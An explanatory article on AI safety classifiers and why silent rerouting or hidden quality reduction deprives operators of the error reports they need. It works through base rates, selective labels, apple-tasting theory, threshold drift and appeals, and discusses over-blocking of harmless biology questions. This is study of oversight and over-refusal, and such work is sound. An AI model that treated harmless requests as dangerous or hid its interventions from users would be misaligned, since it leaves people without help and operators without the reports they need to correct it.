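# How hidden safety interventions cut classifiers off from news of their own errors

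## How a safety filter finds out that it was wrong

A safety classifier automatically scores a request to an AI model, or the model's reply, for likely harm. When the score passes a threshold, the classifier triggers an intervention, and the system refuses the request, hands it to a different model, or gives a weakened answer. Email providers, social networks and payment companies run similar filters on messages, posts and card transactions. All of these filters sometimes stop something harmless, and operators can correct them only after learning of the mistake. Operators have to learn of many such mistakes from the people affected, who can report them only if they know that a filter intervened.

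### The giraffe question

A student revising for a biology exam might ask a chatbot what happens to a giraffe population when the environment changes to favour the tallest animals. A safety filter blocked this multiple-choice question, which comes from a real exam. In June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 with nearly all biology requests blocked, a choice it later explained in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). An outside test, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, put 120 academic questions to the model. The filter blocked 43 of them, including all 15 from high-school biology, while an older Anthropic model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120.

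Suppose the system refuses the giraffe question and tells the student that it has refused. The student knows at once and is well placed to recognise the refusal as a mistake. The operator's log records only that the classifier fired, but if the student complains, the operator can learn that it was wrong to.

Now suppose the system passes the question to a weaker model without notice. The question about giraffes is easy, so the answer is probably right and the student has nothing to complain about. Even specialists can miss a switch like this. A commenter on *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay about the same model, was checking the mathematics in a machine-learning paper when a request fell back to Opus 4.8. The work was good enough that the commenter would not have known without the notice. When there is no notice, the student doesn't learn about the switch, and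 the operator has a log entry that looks the same as the entry for a would-be poisoner.

Or suppose the same model answers, but the operator has deliberately made the answer worse. The student may notice that the explanation is thin, but would naturally conclude that the model is bad at biology or that the question was unclear. A complaint saying so would lead the operator to look for the wrong problem. Goldman (2026) reported in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* that Anthropic released the model with a safeguard that worsened answers to some requests about building AI models, then decided to make the safeguard visible after protests.

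### Scores, thresholds and four outcomes

A classifier outputs a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which that number counts as a "yes". Google's teaching page *Thresholds and the confusion matrix* describes a spam filter that scores one email 0.99 and another 0.51. With the threshold at 0.5, both go to the spam folder; at 0.95, only the first does. Raising the threshold generally stops fewer harmless items but lets more harmful ones through, so the right setting depends on how bad each kind of error is.

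Anthropic judged that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, so by its own account the filter also blocks a "safety margin" of requests that are very likely benign. An update in August 2026 narrowed the margin and, in the company's testing, cut biology fallbacks by about 85%. With such a margin, the operator accepts some false positives in advance as a matter of policy, but it still needs to know how many there are and whom they affect.

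The table below shows how a hypothetical classifier handles ten million requests, of which one in 10,000 is harmful. The classifier catches 99% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless ones.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier fires | 990 (correct flags) | 9,999 (false positives) | 10,989 |
| Classifier does not fire | 10 (false negatives, or misses) | 9,989,001 (correctly let through) | 9,989,011 |
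| Total | 1,000 | 9,999,000 | 10,000,000 |

The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests on which the classifier fires: 9,999 out of 9,999,000, or 0.1%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct: 990 out of 10,989, or about 9%. Both describe the same classifier on the same day. For a share *p* of harmful requests, a detection rate *d* and a false positive rate *f*,

precision = *pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

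When *p* is tiny, the second term of the denominator is much larger than the first, because even a thousandth of the harmless requests outnumber nearly all of the harmful ones by ten to one.

Statisticians call the failure to allow for this the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied the idea to computer security. Axelsson imagined a small installation that produces a million log records a day, about 20 of them traces of a break-in. Even a detector that caught every trace would need a false alarm rate of one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be genuine. He concluded that the false alarm rate, rather than the detection rate, limits what such a system can do. Likewise, in the table, perfect detection would raise precision only from 9.0% to 9.1%, while a tenfold cut in the false positive rate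 would raise it to about 50%.

Real harms can be this rare. OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% showed signs of suicidal thinking. It added that useful detection at such rates means tolerating some false positives. Card fraud is more common, at around one payment in 1,000 according to Stripe's *How we built it*, which also says that Stripe's fraud filter wrongly blocks 0.1% of legitimate payments. At those rates, even if the filter caught every fraud, about half of the payments it blocked would be legitimate.

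A filter with low precision can still be a good one. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026), which does similar calculations for defences against impersonation, points out that acceptable precision depends on the burden an intervention imposes. For example, a callback before a large transfer can justify more false alarms than blocking routine calls. But precision falls as harmful items become rarer, so an operator cannot take it from a laboratory test in which half the items are harmful. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text filter, therefore recalculated precision for traffic in which 1%, 5% and 10% of items are harmful, rates still far above those OpenAI reported.

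Calibration is a separate property, and concerns whether the scores mean what they appear to mean. scikit-learn's *Probability calibration*, part of the manual for a widely used software library, gives the standard test: of the items that a well-calibrated classifier scores near 0.8, about 80% really are positive. Choosing a threshold is a further step that relies on this. An operator who wants to block only what is probably harmful can set the threshold at 0.5 if the scores are calibrated, and is guessing if they are not. (A calibrated classifier with the precision in the table would be firing on requests with an average score of only 0.09, which an operator might choose to do if a miss could be a catastrophe.)

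The check requires someone to find out what the items scored 0.8 actually were, including the harmless ones. *Safety-Flag* (2026) tested language models as content moderators and measured the average gap between their stated confidence and their actual accuracy. For one model, Llama-3.1-8B, the gap was 0.030 on harmful items and 0.730 on harmless ones. An operator who heard only about the harmful items would have thought the model's confidence matched its accuracy almost perfectly.

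### Where error labels come from

An error label is a checked judgement of whether a particular classifier decision was right or wrong. Operators can get these labels from roughly six sources: user reports, appeals, staff audits, outside testers, later outcomes and prepared test sets.

User reports are the easiest evidence of errors to collect. In its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, Anthropic asks users to press "Send feedback" when a block seems unrelated to the restricted subjects, and says that such reports help it narrow its filters. Attackers can complain too, so a report is only a claim until someone checks it and it becomes a label. An appeal, in which the user formally asks the operator to reconsider a decision, includes that check. Users can do either only if they know that a decision was made.

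In a staff audit, employees or hired experts read a sample of decisions and mark the wrong ones, without needing anything from users. When harm is rare, auditors can find false positives easily. In the table, 100 flags drawn at random would contain about 91 false positives, whereas an auditor would have to read about a million unflagged requests to find one miss. In theory, then, an operator could learn most of what it needs to know about false positives from its own log, whatever it tells users.

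It is hard to judge whether a request was harmless. As Anthropic notes in its account of the biology filter, skilled attackers make dangerous tasks look like ordinary research, so the text of a request may not be enough to tell. An auditor, unlike the student, has to infer why the request was made. Experts also disagree even when they can see all the material. OpenAI found that clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time when rating whether ChatGPT's replies in mental-health conversations were desirable.

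Outside testers can send a filter questions they already know are harmless, as in the test with the giraffes. A script scored that test by looking for the error message that came back with each block. If the filter had silently passed the questions to Opus 4.8, the same script would have recorded 120 answers and no blocks.

Later outcomes are events in the world that show what an item was. A payment that goes through and proves fraudulent comes back as a dispute from the cardholder. A payment that the filter stopped has no later history, good or bad. Manapat, in *Counterfactual evaluation of machine learning models*, described this problem at Stripe, where the model's scores dictate actions that change the very outcomes from which the company would learn. (Researchers call data of this sort, in which the classifier's own decision determines which items ever get a label, selective labels.)

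Prepared test sets are collections of items labelled in advance. They are repeatable and need no users, so they are the natural substitute when reports stop coming in, but they reveal little beyond how a classifier handles the items they contain. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) tested a new classifier on seven harmless sets and found an average false positive rate of just over 1%. The rate was zero on sets of programming and school mathematics problems but about 3% to 6% on a set of general instructions, depending on the underlying model, so the average depends on which sets are included. If one request in 10,000 were harmful, a false positive rate of 1% would mean that fewer than one flag in 100 was correct.

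*The Entanglement Wall* (2026) found that low false blocking on one harmless benchmark did not carry over to legitimate requests on the same topics as harmful ones, such as those a biology student or a security engineer sends. OpenAI fills its pre-launch tests with deliberately difficult conversations and warns that the error rates on them do not represent ordinary traffic.

### Misses and false positives do not surface alike

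When a filter misses something harmful, the harm tends to attract attention. O'Reilly's *(Mis)Classifications and Sidelining* explains that spam that gets past an email filter lands in the inbox, where the recipient sees it, while a legitimate message in the junk folder may go unseen if the recipient seldom looks there. The recipient is the person best able to identify the missed spam as an error. But if the unseen message is an interview invitation, the recipient can miss the interview without anyone connecting it with the filter.

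Both kinds of error can stay hidden, but false positives are harder to discover than misses. Many misses go unnoticed because someone who gets dangerous instructions from a chatbot has no reason to report it, and any harm that follows may never be traced to the conversation. Still, victims, investigators or journalists may work backwards from the harm and find the miss. Usually the only person who sees a false positive is the one whose harmless request the system blocked, and the damage is something that did not happen. *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* calls it "an invisible cost on legitimate use". The damage goes unseen even when the block is visible, because most people who are blocked will simply rephrase their request.

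When a filter's interventions are hidden, the users who could report a mistake don't know that it happened. *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* argues that the operator then loses both the signal it needs to make the filter more precise and much of the incentive to do so. The operator does lose reports and appeals, but audits and test sets can still reveal some errors. The loss of incentive is more speculative but plausible, because an operator that hears about its misses but seldom about its false positives will tend to lower the threshold, with few complaints to indicate that it has gone too far.

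### Two questions for sorting interventions

What happens to the request, and does the operator tell the user? The answers place every intervention on a small grid.

| What happens to the request | The operator tells the user | The operator does not tell the user |
|---|---|---|
| The system refuses it | Visible block | Silent discard; hard to manage in a chat, where the missing answer gives it away |
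| It goes to another model or destination | Announced fallback | Silent rerouting |
| The same system handles it, deliberately worse | Open reduction, such as a notice that a post will reach fewer people | Quiet quality reduction |

The Fable models openly use two of these, rerouting and refusal. According to Anthropic's help page, most flagged requests go to an Opus model, with a notice and a label on the answer, while attempts to extract the model's hidden reasoning are refused without being sent to another model. A junk folder is a milder form of rerouting because the recipient can open it, though the sender usually isn't told. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a ChatGPT router that directs sensitive parts of a conversation to particular models. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reported that paying users accused the company of secretly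 switching them between models.

Two practices fall outside the grid because the request goes through untouched. In shadow mode, the operator runs a classifier on live traffic but only records its verdicts. In random release, the operator lets through a small random share of the requests it would otherwise block, to learn what they were.

The distinction between the columns can also be unclear within a single product range. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes evaluators running Fable 5 through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The tool recorded each switch to Opus 4.8 in a separate log event rather than in the text of the answer, so evaluators had to search the logs to find out which model they had tested.

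## What the operator's data cannot show when flagged items get no labels

A safety classifier gives each request *x* a score *s*(*x*) and fires when the score reaches a threshold *t*. Let *Y* = 1 if the request was harmful and *Y* = 0 if it was harmless. Let *R* = 1 if the operator ever learns *Y*, and *R* = 0 otherwise. The operator's log contains every request, its score and the classifier's verdict, but it contains *Y* only where *R* = 1.

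In these terms, precision is the probability that *Y* = 1 given that *s*(*x*) ≥ *t*. An operator estimates it as the share of flagged requests with known labels that are harmful. If *R* = 0 for every flagged request, the operator has no labels to use, and the log is consistent with any precision from 0% to 100%.

### Two worlds with the same log

Suppose a filter handles 1,000,000 requests and flags 1,000 of them. It also misses 50 harmful requests, and the operator eventually hears about all 50. These facts are the same in both scenarios below.

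| | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Requests | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Flags | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Misses | 50 | 50 |
| Harmful requests among the flags | 900 | 100 |
| Harmless requests among the flags | 100 | 900 |
| Precision | 90% | 10% |
| Share of all harmful requests that the filter catches | 95% | 67% |

The operator can see only the top three rows. In World A, the filter is working well, and an operator who loosened it would probably release a lot of harmful requests. In World B, nine out of ten requests it stops are harmless. But the two logs are identical, so any rule for setting the threshold from the log sets the same threshold in both worlds. More traffic doesn't help, because ten million requests would give the operator 10,000 unlabelled flags instead of 1,000.

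The operator doesn't know how common harm is either. World A has 950 harmful requests and World B has 150, so the catch rates differ even though the operator has a complete list of misses in both. If the operator announced that it had stopped 1,000 attacks, it would overstate the number by 100 in World A and by 900 in World B.

Labeling a small random sample of flags is usually enough to distinguish World A from World B. If staff checked 20 random flags, they would expect to find about 2 harmless requests in World A and 18 in World B. The chance of finding 10 or more harmless requests in World A is below one in 100,000. Complaints are weaker evidence, because the operator doesn't know what share of wrongly blocked users complain. Forty-five confirmed complaints could come from World A, if 45% of wrongly blocked users complain, or from World B, if 5% do. The operator can conclude only that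 at least 45 flags were wrong.

In general, if the operator learns the labels of a share *r* of its flags, and a share *a* of those turn out harmful, then

*ra* ≤ precision ≤ *ra* + (1 − *r*).

The gap between the two limits is 1 − *r*. With 45 complaints about 1,000 flags, *r* is 0.045 and *a* is zero, so precision could be anywhere from 0 to 95.5%. An operator can narrow this range only if it has reason to think the labelled flags resemble the others, which it would have if the labelled flags were a random sample but doesn't have when they come from complaints.

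### Stricter thresholds are easier to evaluate than looser ones

Researchers worked out much of this theory for bail and lending. In *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues studied judges who decide whether to release defendants before trial. The court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge releases them, so the cases with known outcomes are not a random sample of defendants.

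Selective labels hide some errors more than others. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, recalls advising a company that wanted to automate small loans. Where the proposed model would have refused a loan that human loan officers had made, it was easy to evaluate, because the repayment record showed whether the refusal would have been right. There was no such record for loans that the model would have made but the officers had not.

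The same goes for a filter's threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8. If the operator is considering lowering it to 0.7, it can check how many of the requests scored between 0.7 and 0.8 led to trouble, because the filter let them through. If it is considering raising the threshold to 0.9, it can't check the requests scored between 0.8 and 0.9 in the same way, because the filter stopped all of them. An operator that requires evidence for any change will therefore find it much easier to justify tightening the filter than loosening it.

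D'Amour's article explains a theorem by Ben-Michael and colleagues that measures this uncertainty. If each miss has a weight of 1 and each false positive a weight of ℓ, the uncertainty about the difference in weighted error rate between a proposed policy and the live one is (1 + ℓ) times the share of all cases that the live policy rejects and the proposed one would accept. If raising the threshold to 0.9 would release 600 of the 1,000 flags, and both kinds of error count equally, the change could produce anything from 600 fewer errors to 600 more. Stricter policies would release none of the flags, so their uncertainty is zero.

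A randomised trial can show how many false positives a looser threshold avoids, even if no flags are labelled, as long as the operator hears about every miss. Suppose the operator runs one threshold on a million randomly chosen requests and a looser one on another million. The stricter threshold produces 1,000 flags and 50 misses, and the looser one 400 flags and 110 misses. Both groups contain about the same number of harmful requests, so the 60 extra misses mean about 60 fewer correct flags. Total flags fell by 600, so the looser threshold produced about 540 fewer false positives. The operator still doesn't know whether the 400 requests that both thresholds would stop were harmful.

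Lakkaraju and colleagues' method, contraction, relies on judges differing in leniency. It starts with the defendants whom the most lenient judges released, because they are the widest range of people with known outcomes. An algorithm then selects the riskiest of them for detention until its release rate matches a stricter judge's, and the researchers compare how many of the remaining defendants failed to return with how many of those the stricter judge released did. They tried it on data from health care, insurance and criminal justice. The method doesn't work for a single filter that applies one threshold to everyone, because there is no more lenient filter to supply outcomes for the items it flags.

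Statisticians have more general corrections for missing labels, most of which give extra weight to labelled items of a kind that seldom gets a label. If one in ten requests of some kind has a label, each labelled one counts ten times. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) points out that this requires every item to have some chance of a label, which is rarely a reasonable assumption because cases that look clear-cut to the decision-makers never enter the data. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) likewise obtains exact answers only by assuming that chance and recorded facts alone determine which labels are missing, and that every kind of case has some chance of a label. An automated filter may satisfy the first assumption, since it decides only from the request. But if its fixed threshold blocks every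 request scored 0.9, none of those requests gets a label, and there are no labelled ones to weight.

### Calibration above the threshold

If the threshold is 0.8 and flagged requests get no labels, the operator can run the usual calibration test on requests scored 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. It has no labels for requests scored 0.9, so any calibration curve it draws there is extrapolated from lower scores.

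That continuation can be badly wrong. Suppose 20% of requests scored 0.2 are harmful, 40% of those scored 0.4 and 60% of those scored 0.6. Continuing the pattern gives 90% at 0.9, but the true figure could be 30%. This would happen if the classifier gave high scores to requests that use the vocabulary of toxins, so that harmless exam questions on the subject made up two thirds of the requests scored 0.9, and 90% of the rest were harmful. No amount of data from below 0.8 would reveal this. Software that corrects miscalibrated scores doesn't fix the problem, because the operator can only fit the correction to the same labelled requests.

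An operator can extrapolate more carefully by assuming a limit on how fast the chance of harm changes from one request to a similar one. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) does this for a simulated lender that learns about repayment only when it grants a loan. If the lender knows the repayment rate for one kind of applicant, the rate for another kind at distance *d* must lie within *Ld* of it, where *L* is the assumed limit. In the simulation, this narrowed the range of possible repayment rates for rejected applicants to about eight percentage points on average.

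The difficulty with this approach is estimating *L*. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that a lender with a fixed threshold cannot do so from accepted applicants alone. Their main experiments assumed that the lender knew *L*, though the results barely changed when the lender's value was wrong by half. In an additional experiment, they estimated *L* from a small set of applicants accepted at random. Biology questions seem a hard case for this approach because a small change of wording can turn a harmless question into a dangerous one.

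### Retraining on the filter's own verdicts

Operators often retrain a classifier on recent traffic and must decide what to do with flagged requests that have no labels. They could leave these requests out of the training data, or keep them and treat every flag as confirmed harm.

A toy example shows how differently the two choices can turn out. Twelve topics are arranged in a row, with similar topics next to each other, and each gets 1,000 requests per round. On topic 12, the dangerous one, 60% of requests are harmful, compared with 1% on every other topic. After each round, the operator retrains the classifier on that round's data alone. The classifier estimates a topic's danger by pooling its labels with those of its immediate neighbours, and it blocks the topic if at least 30% of the pooled labels mark requests as harmful. With complete labels, it would block topic 12 and nothing else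 in every round. In this example, the classifier starts out blocking only topic 12, and the operator always learns whether the requests that get through are harmful.

| | Topics blocked | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests let through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 12 | 400 | 110 |
| **Flags treated as harm** | | | |
| Round 1 | 11–12 | 1,390 | 100 |
| Round 2 | 10–12 | 2,380 | 90 |
| Round 3 | 9–12 | 3,370 | 80 |
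| **Flags left out** | | | |
| Round 1 | none | 0 | 710 |
| Round 2 | 12 | 400 | 110 |
| Round 3 | none | 0 | 710 |

When the operator counts every flagged item as harmful, topic 12 enters the training data as 100% harmful instead of 60%. This raises the pooled figure for topic 11 from 21% to 34%, so the classifier blocks topic 11 as well. In the next round topic 11 also counts as 100% harmful, and the classifier blocks topic 10 too. Precision falls from 60% to 16% in three rounds. The operator doesn't see this because its own data count every flag as correct and show fewer misses each round, so the filter appears to improve steadily.

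When the operator leaves flagged items out of the training data, the classifier has no examples from topic 12. It treats the topic like the harmless one next to it and stops blocking it. Many harmful requests then get through, the operator notices, and the next round of training makes the classifier block the topic again. The classifier keeps alternating between blocking and allowing the topic rather than drifting towards strictness.

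Leaving flagged items unlabelled can also make an error persist. Valdrighi and colleagues give an example in which every loan applicant would repay. Nine tenths of the applicants belong to one group and a tenth to another, and the model has a single weight that raises the small group's scores and lowers the large group's. If the weight is positive, the lender rejects everyone in the large group. It then sees repayments only from the small group, and retraining pushes the weight as high as the model permits. With complete data, the weight would drop to zero and the lender would accept everyone. The applicants' behaviour never changes, so the error comes entirely from the missing labels.

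In the toy example, keeping the data from earlier rounds would steady the filter, since the classifier would still have examples of topic 12 to train on, but this may not help in general. Valdrighi and colleagues ran their simulated lender for 400 rounds with 100,000 applicants in each, and a method that reused data from earlier rounds performed almost identically to one that dropped the rejected applicants. Their own method kept the rejected applicants in the data and assumed that the model's error on them was close to the worst case. Of the methods they compared, it came closest to the result a lender with complete labels would have reached.

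Operators can also check verdicts before learning from them. *Case as Judge* (2026) describes a moderation system that decides new cases by comparing them with a library of old ones. Twenty senior moderators labelled the first cases. The system stores its later verdicts in a separate log, which it doesn't consult when judging new posts, and human moderators audit a sample of that log against the current policy. Before adding a case to the library, the operator sets how similar a new post must be for the case to count as a vote, partly by testing how many safe posts the case would wrongly catch. In the toy example, an operator using such checks would find that 40% of the flags on topic 12 were wrong before those flags could affect the verdict on topic 11.

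### How a threshold drifts towards strictness

Even an operator that never retrains its classifier has to set a threshold, and may adjust it in response to the errors it hears about. Suppose a miss is *k* times as harmful as a false positive. The operator hears about every miss but only a share *q* of false positives, and it assumes that these are all the errors the classifier made.

Now let it raise the threshold very slightly, so that a few more requests get through, and let *h* be the share of those requests that are harmful. For each request released, the operator can expect *h* extra misses, at a cost of *kh*. It also avoids 1 − *h* false positives, but it would have heard about only *q*(1 − *h*) of them. It will keep raising the threshold while the visible saving exceeds the visible cost, and keep lowering it while the reverse is true. It settles where

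*kh* = *q*(1 − *h*), or equivalently *h* = *q* / (*k* + *q*).

At that point the marginal loss from misses is *q* times the marginal loss from false positives, when the two should be equal. The table shows the result for *k* = 9.

| Share of false positives the operator hears about | It blocks a request when the chance of harm exceeds | Harmless requests stopped per harmful one, among requests right at the threshold |
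|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10% | 9 |
| 50% | 5.3% | 18 |
| 10% | 1.1% | 90 |
| 1% | 0.11% | 900 |

The operator considers one miss as bad as nine false positives, so with full information it accepts up to nine false positives to prevent one miss. If it hears about only 1% of false positives, it accepts 900 while believing that it accepts nine. As *q*, the share of false positives it hears about, approaches zero, the operator blocks items with lower and lower chances of harm, and in the limit it blocks everything that carries any risk.

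An operator that knew *q* could correct for it, provided *q* was above zero. If one wrongly blocked user in ten complains, it should count each complaint ten times, but if none complain, there is nothing to multiply. To know *q*, the operator would need an independent measure of the number of false positives, which the logs in the two-worlds example don't contain.

This is an illustration, and nobody has measured such a drift in a deployed AI filter. The model assumes that harm becomes likelier as the score rises, that the mix of requests stays the same, and that the operator sets its threshold by counting known errors. Real operators also notice when customers leave, when journalists run tests, or when usage of a product drops after an update. And they don't always set thresholds by counting. Anthropic set the safety margin on its biology filter in advance and later narrowed it, which is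 movement in the opposite direction. (It was telling users about those blocks, so the case is not a test of what happens when an operator hides them.)

The model also treats the operator as caring equally about both kinds of error once it learns of them. D'Amour notes that in lending, the errors that show up in the data reduce the lender's own profits, while the invisible ones mainly hurt the applicant. A company in that position may have little reason to look for the invisible errors.

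### Apple tasting

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992) studied the mathematics of learning from one-sided feedback in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*. Their learner accepts or rejects items one at a time and finds out whether an item was good only if it accepts it, just as a shopper learns whether an apple is rotten only by biting into it. The learner makes a mistake when it accepts a bad item, which for a safety filter is a miss, or rejects a good one, which is a false positive. They gave a fuller treatment in *Apple tasting* (2000).

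They found a way to convert an ordinary learning method, which expects to hear the truth after every decision, into one that copes with one-sided feedback. Suppose the ordinary method wrongly accepts at most *a* items and wrongly rejects at most *w*. Over *T* items, the converted method makes on average at most

*a* + 2√(*Tw*)

mistakes, as Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the result. With a million items and *a* = *w* = 10, the limit is about 6,300 mistakes, compared with 20 for a learner that always hears the truth.

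The square root comes from a trade-off. The converted method follows the ordinary one except that, with a small probability *p*, it accepts an item that the ordinary one would reject. These experiments cause at most *pT* mistakes on average, because the items may be bad. They also uncover wrong rejections, but each of the *w* wrong rejections happens about 1/*p* times before an experiment reveals it, which adds about *w*/*p* mistakes. The sum *pT* + *w*/*p* is smallest when *p* = √(*w*/*T*), where it equals 2√(*Tw*). In the example, the learner should taste about one in 316 of the apples it would otherwise throw away, which is the idea behind random release. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If accepting a bad item could be a catastrophe, the best *p* is much smaller, and for some subjects it may be zero.

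Helmbold and colleagues also proved that no method can do very much better in general. Suppose every ordinary method with full feedback makes at least *a* wrong acceptances or at least *w* wrong rejections. Then the average number of mistakes made by any learner with one-sided feedback is at least half the smaller of *a* and ½√(*Tw*).

The harm from missing feedback depends on what the learner has to find out. Raman and colleagues compare two problems that are equally easy with full feedback. In the first, every variety of apple is good except one, and the learner doesn't know which. It can taste everything, make one mistake, and avoid that variety from then on. In the second, every variety is rotten except one. A learner that rejects everything gets no information, so it has to keep tasting apples that are almost certainly rotten or risk throwing away the good variety every time it appears.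 Its mistakes grow with the square root of the number of apples it sees. A filter that starts by letting requests through is closer to the first problem, and one that starts by blocking a whole subject is closer to the second.

For problems in which some rule classifies every item correctly, Raman and colleagues show that the number of mistakes must either stay constant, grow with √*T*, or grow in proportion to *T*. With full feedback, the √*T* case doesn't exist. So one-sided feedback can turn a fixed number of mistakes into one that keeps rising with traffic, though more slowly than the traffic. Chase and Mehalel (2024), in *Deterministic Apple Tasting*, showed that a learner can achieve these growth rates by using a fixed rule, rather than random choices, to decide which doubtful items to accept, though the limit on its mistakes is slightly higher.

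The newest work, *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026), lets the learner choose which item to examine next. Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami compare this to a company choosing which job applicants to interview. An operator with a pile of logged requests to check is in a fairly similar position. Being able to choose helps with some problems, where mistakes grow no faster than the logarithm of the number of items. On other problems, mistakes still grow at roughly the square root, however the learner chooses. For a million items, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000. If no rule fits the data perfectly, which is surely the case for judgements of harm, all the learnable problems are of the square-root kind.

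These are limits for the worst case, and practical systems can behave differently. *Practical learning from one-sided feedback* (Sculley, 2007) studied applications such as spam filtering for users who never open the spam folder. One-sided feedback can severely impair learners such as the perceptron, which adjusts itself only after a mistake. The filter is corrected only for spam that reached the inbox, so every adjustment makes it stricter, and legitimate messages in the spam folder never reverse this. Here the learning rule alone produces the drift described above, without any operator weighing trade-offs.

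Sculley found that the apple-tasting conversion fixes this but may request more labels than it needs. Two alternatives could do significantly better in experiments, even when one class was rare. One requests labels selectively. The other is an unmodified margin-based learner, which also adjusts itself after correct decisions near its boundary. When a legitimate message only just reaches the inbox, the learner moves the boundary outwards, so similar messages get through and supply more labels. This is encouraging for filters whose harmless traffic is spread continuously across the boundary. It would help less with a filter that blocks an entire subject, because few legitimate requests would fall just on the permitted side.

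### When misses stay hidden too

The theory fits AI safety filters poorly, mainly because an operator whose model answers a dangerous question may never find out, whereas a shopper who bites into a rotten apple knows at once. *R* is therefore zero for many unflagged requests too. In the two-worlds example, the 50 known misses might be all the misses or only 50 out of 5,000.

Late feedback makes this worse. *Learning Personalized Memory Gating from Delayed One-Sided Feedback* (2026) studies software that decides which facts about a user to store. If the software skips a fact, it gets no feedback on that choice. If it stores one, the record starts at 0 and later changes to 1 only if storing the fact was right, so a 0 can mean either that the choice was wrong or that the feedback hasn't arrived yet. An operator faces the same ambiguity with every request it lets through, because a lack of reported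 harm is weak evidence that no harm occurred.

Hidden misses also change the drift calculation. If the operator hears about only a share *m* of misses, its threshold settles where *mkh* = *q*(1 − *h*), so for a given *k* the threshold depends on the ratio of *q* to *m*. If the operator hears about 2% of each kind of error, it still ends up at the correct threshold. Suppose instead that blocks are visible and it hears about 20% of false positives but only 2% of misses. With *k* = 9, it would block only requests with more than a 53% chance of being harmful, when it should block anything above 10%. If it now hides its interventions and *q* falls to 0.2%, the threshold drops to 1.1%. Hiding interventions always makes the threshold stricter in this model, but where misses are mostly invisible, the operator may have been too lenient before.

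*LiSA* (2026), which proposes a way to adapt safety filters for AI agents, notes that developers typically specify these filters before release and leave them largely fixed. Failures are sparse, feedback comes as occasional user reports, and repeated retraining is often impractical. For such a filter, retraining loops are less of a worry than a poor initial threshold that nobody has the evidence to correct.

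Safety filters have an easier problem than lenders in one respect. If a bank refuses a loan, nobody will ever know for certain whether the applicant would have repaid it. But the student who asked about giraffes already knew that the question came from an exam. The student could give the operator this missing label, though the operator would still have to check it.

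## How an appeal becomes an error label, and where the chain breaks

The student who asked about giraffes knows that the filter was wrong, but several steps have to succeed before the people who could correct it find out. The student has to notice a problem, blame the filter for it, and report it or appeal. A reviewer has to reach the right verdict, and someone has to pass that verdict to the team that tunes the classifier. If any step fails, the operator gets no usable error label.

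### Multiplying the steps

Suppose a filter produces *N* false positives. Let *p*₁ be the chance that an affected user notices a problem, *p*₂ the chance that a user who has noticed blames the filter, and *p*₃ the chance that such a user complains. Let *p*₄ be the chance that a reviewer upholds a justified complaint, and *p*₅ the chance that the verdict reaches the tuning team. The operator can then expect

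*N* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × *p*₃ × *p*₄ × *p*₅

error labels. The table works this out for 10,000 false positives. All the probabilities are invented, and *p*₅ is set at 1, as if every correct verdict reached the tuning team.

| | Visible block | Silent rerouting | Quiet quality reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| User notices a problem | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| User blames the filter | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.05 |
| User complains | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
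| Reviewer upholds the complaint | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Error labels from 10,000 false positives | 360 | 6 | 0.4 |

Everyone notices a visible block, but in this example 10% of users mistake it for a technical fault and the other 90% blame the filter. When the system silently reroutes a request, only 5% of users notice anything, and 30% of those blame the filter, so silent rerouting produces one-sixtieth as many labels. Users' willingness to complain and reviewers' skill are the same in all three columns, so the differences come entirely from what users know.

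In reality, people who catch a silent switch may be angrier than people who read a polite notice. But even if every one of them complained, the operator would get only 120 labels. The gap would narrow if silent switches were easy to spot. If half of the users noticed and nine in ten of those blamed the filter, silent rerouting would produce 180 labels. (An announced fallback should do about as well as a visible block on noticing, but a user who gets a usable answer has less reason to complain.)

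An operator with 360 labels can sort them by subject and see whether most concern biology, for example. With six, the operator learns little more than that the filter sometimes errs. If 10,000 mistakes produce an average of 0.4 labels, then about two times in three they will produce none.

Multiplying the five probabilities gives *q* in the drift model, the share of false positives that the operator hears about. For the visible block, *q* is 3.6%. With the costs in that model's table, the operator would stop 250 harmless requests for each harmful one at the threshold, instead of nine. With silent rerouting, it would stop 15,000. So visible blocks don't prevent the drift by themselves, but they give the operator enough labels to correct for it if the operator can estimate *q*.

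### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Platforms often publish the share of appealed decisions that they reversed, which readers can easily mistake for the share of all decisions that were wrong. Suppose a platform removes 1,000,000 posts, users appeal 3% of the removals (30,000), and reviewers reverse 40% of those appealed (12,000). The platform has then confirmed mistakes in 1.2% of its removals and learned nothing about the 970,000 that nobody appealed. Even if its reviewers are always right, the true error rate could be anywhere from 1.2% to 98.2%.

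Where it falls in that range depends on who appeals. If people whose posts broke no rule are *w* times as likely to appeal as people whose posts did, then

odds that a removal was wrong = odds that an appealed removal was wrong / *w*.

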